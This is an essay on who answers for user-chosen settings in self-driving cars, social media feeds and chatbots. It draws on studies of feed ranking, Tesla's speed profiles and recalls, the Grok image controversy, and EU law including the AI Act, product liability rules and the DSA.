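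Contissa and colleagues point out that, under the last setting, the car could drive on and kill a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 2% risk, even though swerving would probably have killed nobody. The passenger might be entirely satisfied with the car despite the pedestrian's death.

They want the law to decide how far a setting may favour passengers, and expect passengers who choose selfish settings to pay more for insurance. But they also see problems with fixed settings. If manufacturers chose the setting, competition for customers would push them towards protecting passengers. If the law required impartiality, many people might refuse to use self-driving cars, even if the cars were much safer than human drivers.

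### Why everyone might choose the selfish setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that autonomous vehicles should have one compulsory ethics setting that minimises harm to everyone affected. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they reasoned that if people could choose, even those willing to sacrifice themselves for a greater number would notice that selfish passengers were taking advantage of them, and would eventually switch to a selfish setting. More people would then die than if everyone had stayed impartial.

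This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if they had all cooperated. The numbers below are invented and show your yearly risk of dying in a crash, in deaths per ten million people:

| | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| You choose impartial | 2 | 4 |
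| You choose selfish | 1 | 3 |

The selfish setting cuts a person's risk from 2 to 1 if everyone else is impartial, and from 4 to 3 if everyone else is selfish. Everyone can reason this way, so everyone ends up with a risk of 3 when they could all have had 2. Nobody can fix this alone, because anyone who switches back raises their own risk to 4.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of student slides on the argument, gives an example with three people in two cars. The compulsory setting leads to one expected death and selfish settings lead to 1.5. These figures make sense if one car carries two people, the other carries one, and everyone in one of the cars must die. The compulsory setting is impartial, so it always saves the pair. If each car protects its own passengers and both are equally likely to succeed, one person dies half the time and two die the other half. Someone who did not know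 which seat she would get would have a one-in-three chance of dying under the compulsory setting and a one-in-two chance under selfish settings.

### Changing the payoffs

The dilemma disappears if the selfish setting has a large enough drawback. Suppose people dislike a higher insurance premium, or the thought of endangering a stranger, as much as 1.5 extra points of risk. The selfish row of the table then becomes 2.5 and 4.5, and the impartial setting is better whatever others do. With these numbers, any drawback equivalent to more than 1 point has the same effect, so a government could leave the choice to passengers and tax the selfish setting.

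Alternatively, people might feel guilty only about taking advantage of others who are impartial. The selfish row would then be 2.5 and 3. Each person would want to be impartial if the others were, and selfish if they were not. Either behaviour could last once everyone had adopted it, so a good default and some confidence in other people might be enough for everyone to be impartial.

Evidence about what people want is mixed. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants thought it morally better for a car to sacrifice its passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians, even when they imagined their own child in the car. But Contissa and colleagues report that people in this line of research preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers, and that most seemed to disapprove of a law requiring impartial cars. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% said they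 would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

People may be more generous when they risk only a small chance of harm. In Krügel's representative survey in Germany, participants chose manoeuvres for self-driving cars and were willing to take on some risk themselves to benefit other road users. Choosing between risks is probably closer to real driving than choosing between two certain deaths. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* similarly objects to the whole debate because cars make a series of decisions under uncertainty, and engineers may be unable to foresee the right ones. People may therefore be less tempted to be selfish than the table suggests.

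The argument also assumes that everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a potential victim. A child who walks to school and never rides in a self-driving car has no setting to choose. Selfish settings can only hurt her, so she has a stronger claim to a shared rule than the passengers do, whether or not the passengers face a prisoner's dilemma. Passengers might also agree on a rule that minimises the danger to one another but gives no weight to people on foot.

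The table also leaves out people who would rather keep driving. Suppose human drivers have a risk of 10 on the same scale, and one person in eight keeps driving because the impartial setting is compulsory. The average risk would be 3, the same as if everyone had a selfish self-driving car. If more people refused, the rule would increase deaths. This calculation does not include the danger that human drivers pose to others, which would make refusals even more harmful.

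### Feeds and political hostility

People already change their social media feeds, and their feeds may affect how they feel about strangers. Political scientists call hostility between supporters of opposing parties affective polarisation. They often measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm).

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested whether different rankings could reduce this hostility. Through a browser extension, they changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit, over six months around the 2024 presidential election. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

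- One raised "bridging" posts, such as those showing curiosity or compassion.
- Another did the same and also lowered insulting or outraged posts.
- "Add News" inserted stories from credible outlets across the political spectrum.
- "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- "Diverse Approval" replaced some political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties.

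Across all five, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change. The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, as they felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this narrowing with a rise in hostility of about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades.

They also reported slightly worse experiences on social media:

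| Ranking | Change in hostility, in standard deviations | Change in reported experience, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| All five combined | −0.027 | −0.038 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 |
| Raise bridging posts, lower toxic ones | −0.042 | No significant change |
| Challenging Stereotypes | No significant change | −0.064 |

A company that judged rankings only by users' experiences would reject Add News, one of the two rankings that clearly reduced hostility. The other did not significantly worsen users' experiences, so what is good for users need not conflict with what is good for others. Daily time on the platforms fell by about 20 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by about 20 seconds on X.

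The fall in hostility is not certain. Only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine changed significantly, and the final survey received only 3,739 responses. Participants' empathy with the other side and their support for political violence did not change significantly. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so the same rankings might have larger effects if a platform adopted them.

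### Two experiments on X

A shorter experiment found somewhat larger effects by targeting hostile posts directly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people. The researchers used a language model to check political posts on X for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. They changed the feeds for the last seven days.

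Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than people with unchanged feeds, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Yet 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so a satisfaction survey could easily have missed the change in how they felt about millions of other people.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues studied the choice X gave its users in 2023 between a chronological feed of accounts they followed and a feed selected by X's algorithm. The researchers paid 4,965 Americans to use one or the other for about seven weeks.

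For people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on moved their political views to the right. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties.

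Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had a lasting influence on whom people followed. It led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. Switching off an algorithm may therefore not undo its effects. But people who had already chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who had not, which could explain part of the result.

Experiments on rankings designed by researchers found changes in hostility, but this one did not, probably because X's two feeds differ in many ways at once. For example, the algorithmic feed shows more political activists but also more entertainment.

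### What people might choose for themselves

In all three of these experiments, researchers assigned feeds at random rather than letting users set their own. Random assignment is a good way to measure a feed's effects, but it provides little evidence about who would choose that feed.

The results of Piccardi and colleagues suggest that the effect on society depends on how many people choose more hostility in their feeds and how many choose less. Suppose that 30 users in 100 ask for less hostility, 10 ask for more and 60 change nothing. If the feeds affected them as they did the study's participants, the average feeling towards the other party would warm by about 0.4 degrees. Giving everyone the less hostile feed would warm it by 2.1 degrees. If equal numbers asked for more and less hostility, the average would cool slightly.

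Even 0.4 degrees may be an overestimate. People who ask for a calmer feed may already be fairly calm, while those who most enjoy attacks on the other party have little reason to give them up. A personal setting could then help the people who least needed it and increase anger among those who were already the angriest.

Some evidence indicates that people can reduce their own hostility if someone suggests how. Stray and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Levy, who asked people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side of politics. Hostility fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, roughly as much as under the imposed rankings. The participants chose to subscribe, but they might not have thought of it without being asked.

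These studies all measured what participants thought and felt, and none followed the people whom participants might have insulted, refused to hire or voted against. Harm to those people is plausible, but the experiments do not show how large it is.

### How other people's clicks change a feed

People can also affect one another's feeds directly, because platforms use one person's clicks to decide what to show others. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, built a model of how this could push moderate readers towards extreme news. It rests on three assumptions, which they checked with 432 people:

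- Readers click more on articles near the top of a list. Each place higher raised the chance of a click by about 9%, so the first of ten articles would get roughly twice as many clicks as the last.
- Readers prefer articles that share their politics.
- Readers with extreme views like or share more of what they click. They did so about half the time, compared with 30% to 40% for moderates and centrists.

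In the model, each click gives an article one point, and the platform can add a bonus if the reader likes or shares it. The platform can also personalise the ranking by giving less weight to clicks from people whose politics differ from the reader's. With full personalisation, left-leaning readers see a ranking based only on the clicks of other left-leaning readers.

Suppose 60 moderate left-wing readers click a moderate article and 18 of them like it, while 40 far-left readers click an extreme article and 20 like it. Without a bonus for likes, the moderate article wins by 60 points to 40. With a bonus of 100 points per like, the extreme article wins by 2,040 to 1,860. The next moderate reader sees the extreme article at the top and is more likely to click it, which raises its score further.

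The researchers tested the full loop with 1,534 people, comparing a shared ranking based only on clicks with a personalised one that gave a bonus of 100. Under the personalised ranking, left- and right-leaning readers clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones. Centrist readers' choices did not change significantly.

D'Ignazi and colleagues did not test personalisation without the bonus on real people, although it had the stronger effect on polarisation in their simulations. They also measured clicks but not changes in opinion. The personalisation was based on those clicks, not on readers' requests. A feed that ranked posts only by its owner's written instructions would break this loop. But if a platform used everyone's requests to infer what similar people want, the users who made the most requests could shape the feeds of those who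 made none.

### Rules from above have victims too

Supporters of user control can reply that somebody always sets the ranking, and most people never choose it. When the experiment on X began, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. If that feed moves its readers to the right, people who have never used X may be affected by the results of an election it influenced. Taking choices away from users would give X's owner more of this influence.

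Rankings designed with better intentions can still disadvantage people who did not choose them. Stray and colleagues tested rankings that relied on software to judge which posts were compassionate or would appeal to both parties. Someone has to decide what those words mean, and fewer people could end up seeing posts by a campaigner who has good reason to be angry. The platform's setting would then affect her as a third party, just as another user's setting could.

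Platforms may be able to limit personalisation without taking control away from users. The University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you* describes a study of 163 people who used simulated feeds. More random variety made them more open to other views, and the researchers recommend adding some to feeds that users still control.

Bracanović objects to ethical settings in cars whether the passenger or the state chooses them. He argues that a selfish passenger uses other people merely as a means to her own survival, and that a state that orders cars to sacrifice the few for the many also uses people as means and takes a moral decision away from them. He would prefer cars with no rule for choosing between lives. Krügel gives a reason to doubt that this is possible, since self-driving cars distribute risk even in ordinary traffic, whether or not this is called an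 ethics setting. For example, a car that leaves more room for a cyclist may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic.

Still, a shared rule has one advantage over individual settings, even though both are imposed on pedestrians. A pedestrian can find out what the law requires of every car and campaign to change it, but she can't see how the car coming towards her is set.

Shared rules about speech are harder to get right, as disabled users know from experience. One creator told Heung and colleagues that platforms had treated her posts as hate speech because she addressed someone as an "able-bodied Savior". The researchers also cite a study in which software rated drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Many of Heung and colleagues' participants wanted platforms to do more about ableist abuse but did not trust them to recognise it.

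## Who sets the limits and who answers for a user's choice

When a car injures a pedestrian because of one of its settings, someone has to answer for it. Companies tend to say that users are responsible for what they choose. Regulators have sometimes agreed but still pressed the company to change its product.

Answering for a choice can mean deserving blame, paying for the damage, or having to prevent it from happening again, so different parties can answer for the same choice in different ways. A driver may deserve blame for speeding, but only the manufacturer can remove a speeding option from every car.

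### When a choice is the user's own

Philosophers have long tied responsibility to knowledge and control. Someone who picks a setting has a good deal of both if she meets three conditions:

- She knew roughly what the setting would do, or could easily have found out.
- She had a real alternative, meaning one she could find and use without giving up much.
- She had power over the outcome, because her choice made a difference and she could stop or undo its effects.

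A user's responsibility for a choice is a matter of degree. Someone who asks a chatbot for more warmth can answer for its friendlier tone, but hardly for any mistakes that come with it. Most people in the loan experiments never saw how their corrections affected foreign or older applicants. The blind Facebook users who could not find a control had no real alternative to the default, even though the control existed.

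Users can also lose control over the outcome after they have made a choice. In October 2025 a Tesla owner complained to the US road-safety regulator about Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. According to the complaint to NHTSA (2025), an update had removed the option to cap the car's speed at, say, 10% above the limit in the Standard profile, and the car now often sped on highways. This is one owner's account, but if it is right, the owner had chosen a moderate profile and could now keep the speed down only by braking or switching the software off.

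The condition about alternatives is the most disputed. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that people can be responsible even when they could not have done otherwise. Suppose a man happily selects his car's fastest driving mode and crashes, but a fault would have made the car go just as fast in any mode. Many people would still blame him because he wanted the speed and chose it. But it would be odd to make him pay for the whole crash, since the fault would have caused it whatever he selected.

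The same conditions apply to companies. A provider usually knows more about a setting than its users do, could have decided not to offer it, and can withdraw it from everyone at once. The provider and the user can both be fully responsible for the same harm, just as two people who push a stolen car into a river together are each fully responsible for doing so.

### Three tiers of control

Kirk and colleagues proposed a middle position in 2023, between letting users decide everything and letting them decide nothing. They sort a chatbot's possible behaviour into three tiers:

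| Tier | What it covers | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| One | Answers that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence | The law sets the limit, and the company that supplies the model must apply it |
| Two | Whatever a company chooses to forbid or require, such as several viewpoints on a contentious question | The model's supplier, or a company that builds an application with it |
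| Three | What remains, such as tone | The user |

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the supplier blocks advice on making bombs, neither an application built on the model nor its user can switch that advice back on. Kirk and colleagues think it may be fine for someone to want a rude or sarcastic chatbot, but a racist one could seriously harm other people. They would have the chatbot refuse most Tier One requests, while a Tier Two request might get a warning or an offer of support.

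This framework fits the conditions of responsibility fairly well, because users answer for choices that somebody has deliberately left to them, and companies answer for the range of choices. But beyond material that is already illegal, Kirk and colleagues leave open which restrictions belong in which tier. They also assume that companies will act in good faith or that regulators will make them. Anyone with enough skill and computing power can run a freely available model and ignore the upper tiers.

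The model's supplier has the most power because its restrictions bind every company that builds on the model. People affected by someone else's settings have no direct say in the limits, so they depend on lawmakers and companies to consider their interests.

### A car that speeds on request

Speeding is a hard case for the tiers because it is illegal and extremely common. Kirk and colleagues wrote about text rather than cars, but both raise the question of whether a provider should offer a setting meant for breaking a law that most people break a little.

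The European version of FSD has a "Speed Offset", which lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the limit. The maximum was originally 50%. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority approved Tesla's request to cut it to 10%, according to Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The difference is large:

| Speed limit | With a 10% offset | With a 50% offset |
|---|---|---|
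| 30 km/h | 33 km/h | 45 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 55 km/h | 75 km/h |
| 100 km/h | 110 km/h | 150 km/h |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car going 10% over the limit needs about 1.2 times the distance to stop once the brakes are on as a car at the limit. A car going 50% over needs 2.25 times as much.

A strict reading of Tier One would forbid any offset. The Swedish Transport Administration took roughly this view in June 2026, when it asked the committee in which EU countries vote on vehicle approvals to reject FSD unless Tesla removed the offset function. In its letter, quoted in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), it warned that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group,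 went further and made a legal case against the function in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

Tesla answers that the human driver is in control and can take over at any time. InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion* adds that drivers can already set the cruise control in other cars above the limit. That is a fair point, but with ordinary cruise control, the driver picks one speed for the road in front of him. An offset is a margin he picks once, and the car can then apply it on roads he was not thinking about, including one past a school.

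After talks with Tesla in September, Germany's transport ministry compromised by backing EU approval with a 10% cap on speeding, arguing that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes help traffic flow. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Tesla also offered to rename the software "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make clear that drivers remain fully responsible. The new name should give drivers a more accurate idea of what they are buying, but it will also make it easier to blame them.

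Sweden has since reversed its opposition, according to the newsletter EVwire. EU approval was still pending at the start of December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date for a vote.

The compromise doesn't fit neatly into any tier. Regulators have accepted a button that lets the car go slightly over the speed limit, the company has agreed to a maximum, and the driver chooses within it. The driver may still get a speeding ticket for using an option that regulators approved.

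### Who had to fix Tesla's driving profiles

In the United States, Tesla has withdrawn a setting that drivers had chosen. From October 2020, some cars with a test version of FSD could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). Drivers had to opt in through a profile called "Assertive", and the function appeared to break state laws that require a complete stop, according to Claims Journal (2022).

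According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the function let a car go through a junction without fully stopping only if visibility was good, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes, but after two meetings with the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), it recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update.

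According to the recall report, all of those cars had the defect, whether or not their drivers had turned the function on, so the drivers' consent did not affect whether a car needed fixing.

A newer profile, "Mad Max", raised the question again in October 2025. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* reports that Tesla had promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than in the Hurry profile. Some drivers said on social media that Mad Max could exceed the speed limit. NHTSA asked Tesla for information, but also said that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle" (Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025)).

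A person who selects a driving mode called Mad Max can't claim she expected the car to drive gently, so she meets the knowledge condition about as well as anyone could. It is less certain that she can control the outcome, because that depends on whether she has time to react to what the car does.

NHTSA was already examining that problem in a wider investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas. It had received 58 reports of FSD breaking traffic laws, for example by driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) repeats that the driver is fully responsible at all times. The investigation also covers whether some of the car's unexpected moves leave the driver too little warning or time to supervise.

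By December the number of reports had risen to 80. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) required Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The letter defines the suspected defect in terms of signals, signs and lane markings, so it does not directly cover drivers who choose to speed. Tesla obtained two extensions, the second in February 2026, according to Electrek (2026).

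In both cases NHTSA dealt with Tesla rather than individual drivers, partly because it regulates manufacturers, while police and courts deal with people who speed. Its choice of target is therefore not a judgment about who was more to blame. But the cases show that a regulator can call the driver "fully responsible" and still ask whether the company made that responsibility impossible to carry out.

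### What people asked Grok to make

A similar argument arose over written requests to Grok, the chatbot built into X. Around the start of 2026, users posted requests for Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the resulting images showed children. X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

This is hard to fault as a statement about users. A man who types such a request knows what he is asking for, can easily refrain, and gets the image only because he asked. But X met the same conditions. It had built the image tool and connected it to a public network, and it could restrict what the tool would produce. It showed this in January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers and then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

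The users' guilt did not stop regulators from investigating X. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service.

This case is much easier to place in the three tiers than speeding. Sexual images of children belong in Tier One under any reading, so the supplier has to block them whatever the user wants. Punishing the user afterwards does not replace that duty, and it does little to help the person in the picture.

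### When changing a system makes someone its provider

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. For high-risk systems, including most software used to assess people's creditworthiness, providers must manage risks and show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign people to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

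Under the Act, someone who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A woman who rewrites her chatbot's custom instructions at home for her own use therefore has no deployer's duties. Other laws still apply to her, so she could be liable if she used the chatbot to commit fraud or defame somebody.

At work, a user's changes can have larger legal consequences. Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

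- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- makes a substantial modification to it
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

A bank might buy a loan model with a built-in correction tool, like the one in the loan experiments. If the provider planned for those corrections and assessed their effects, the bank remains a deployer when its staff use the tool. If the bank instead retrains the model in a way that nobody assessed, and the model no longer meets the accuracy requirements, the bank could become the provider. An employer who turns a general-purpose chatbot into a résumé-screening system could also become a provider.

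The rule gives providers a reason to think about a setting before they offer it. It also means that a user who moves a slider will rarely become a provider, because the original provider put the slider there. Problems are more likely with a correction tool so open-ended that its provider could not realistically have assessed everything people might do with it.

### Who pays for the damage

Directive 2024/2853 on product liability partly determines who compensates an injured person, a question the AI Act does not decide. The Directive treats software as a product. The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it will cover products that reach the market after that date.

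Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product can legally become its manufacturer, but only if they modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then make it available or put it into service. That control includes changes the manufacturer authorises or consents to, and its ability to supply software updates. A carmaker would therefore struggle to argue that a driver had modified the car by choosing a profile from the carmaker's own menu.

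The driver's choice can still affect compensation. In a hypothetical case, a defect in a car's software and the driver's reckless choice of a fast profile together cause a crash. The driver and a cyclist each suffer €100,000 of damage, and a court puts the driver's share of the fault at 40%. The cyclist can claim the full €100,000 from the manufacturer, because under the directive a third person's conduct does not reduce her compensation. The manufacturer may then try to recover some of that money from the driver under national law. The driver's claim could fall to €60,000, because courts may reduce compensation when the injured person is partly at fault.

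This seems a sensible way to treat user-driven personalisation. A user who chooses a setting badly bears some of the cost, and an injured person who had no say in the setting doesn't have to work out which of two parties to pursue for which part of her injury.

But the cyclist has a claim under the directive only if the car was defective. If the car did what its driver asked and a court finds nothing wrong with the design, she will have to rely on other law, such as the rules on drivers' liability. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, including death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination alone does not count, so a woman who asks for a lower salary because a chatbot remembered her sex has no claim under the directive.

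### A choice that stays chosen

For feeds, European law tries to give users a real alternative. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to select one at any time, directly from the part of the app where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed.

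Meta offered such feeds on Facebook and Instagram, but they were hard to find, and the apps kept switching people back. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, took Meta to court in September 2025, shortly before a national election. The Amsterdam District Court ruled in the group's favour on 2 October.

The court asked for much better evidence of a choice than König did, who thought that even someone who leaves a default alone has chosen its trade-offs. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that selecting a feed without profiling takes a deliberate act. The judges therefore found it implausible that someone who merely moved to another part of the app had deliberately changed her mind. Making people repeat the choice every time they opened the app would cause "choice fatigue" and infringe their autonomy.

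The court ordered Meta to keep each Dutch user's choice until the user changed it, and to make the option easy to reach on several home pages and in the Reels video sections. Meta argued that the orders should lapse after the election, and that the work would take six to twelve months, which would have been long after the election. It eventually got until 31 December, and made the changes on 6 January 2026. About 4% of users were not due to see them until mid-March.

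Meta appealed, but before the hearing it withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA. It still disagrees with the finding and said it would contest it in separate proceedings. On 10 March the judges upheld the orders and raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million (Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026)). Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance, rather than 50 under the old one.

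Bits of Freedom lost on some details. The appeal judges thought that a small downward arrow beside "For You" showed clearly enough that there was a menu. People who picked the other feed also lost direct access to features such as Direct Messages, according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, which made that feed less of a real alternative. The courts did not order Meta to restore this access because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim about it.

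Fabbri reports that Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check how the lower courts applied the law. For now, the changes cover only the Netherlands. The Dutch government told the lower house of parliament that the ruling had not created a stricter national standard, and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the DSA.

Meanwhile, the Commission has challenged the default itself. It concluded in preliminary findings in July 2026 that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations encourage compulsive use. Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) describes the demand in its headline. If the findings are confirmed, Meta will have to answer for how its default feed affects users, even though they could have switched to another.

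Fabbri ends by asking whether people will use the controls promised in the DSA. The Commission seems unsure too, since in August 2025 it invited bids for research on, among other things, how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

### Letting outsiders rank the feed

A chronological feed that stays on is still one of the platform's own options. Katarzyna Szymielewicz of the Polish digital-rights group Panoptykon wants EU law to let users replace the platform's ranking with somebody else's. Szymielewicz, in *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, sets out three ways to do this:

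- The Digital Markets Act already requires dominant messaging services to work with competitors. The EU could extend this to social networks, and require dominant platforms to let an independent service take over the ranking.
- A planned Digital Fairness Act could let people use an app of their choice to reach a platform, as people have done with Reddit and Twitter. It could also give them a right to recommendations that serve their interests.
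- The Commission could enforce Article 27 of the DSA more firmly, then interpret it as encouraging platforms to offer outside rankers. A revision of the DSA, which she expects in 2027, could make this explicit.

The Dutch case supports her complaint that platforms have made their alternatives hard to reach and keep. It also suggests the first step alone could take years. A right to plug in a different ranker would be much harder to enforce than a right to keep a chronological feed, because the platform would have to hand over posts and information about who follows whom.

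Outside rankers would also make it harder to decide who is responsible for a feed. Suppose a woman picks a feed run by a health magazine, and the feed repeatedly recommends a dangerous diet. She chose the magazine, the magazine chose the ranking, and the platform hosted the posts. Each could blame the other two. Szymielewicz's essay does not settle how the law should divide responsibility between them. The three tiers would at least give a starting point, with the platform still responsible for removing illegal posts and the magazine responsible for the legal posts it promotes.

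### Whether a setting attracts blame

Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible even if the public blames the user. Critics of user control fear that merely offering a setting encourages the public to blame the user, but direct evidence of this is hard to find.

The closest experiments are about cars controlled jointly by a person and a machine. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge descriptions of fatal crashes. When both the human and the machine had made an error, people tended to blame the human more. This fits the worry that supervising drivers will be blamed for the software's mistakes, but the study was about driving errors, not settings that drivers had chosen beforehand.

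Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by describing the same crash to three groups of people. In the first version, the car has no driving profiles; in the second, it has them but the driver never used the menu; in the third, the driver chose the fastest profile. Participants would rate the driver and the manufacturer separately, since blame for one need not reduce blame for the other.

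It would be unsurprising, and mostly fair, if people blamed the driver more in the third version. Comparing the first two versions is more informative, because the driver's actions and the car's behaviour are identical in both. If people blamed her more in the second version, it would be because the menu was there, even though she never opened it.
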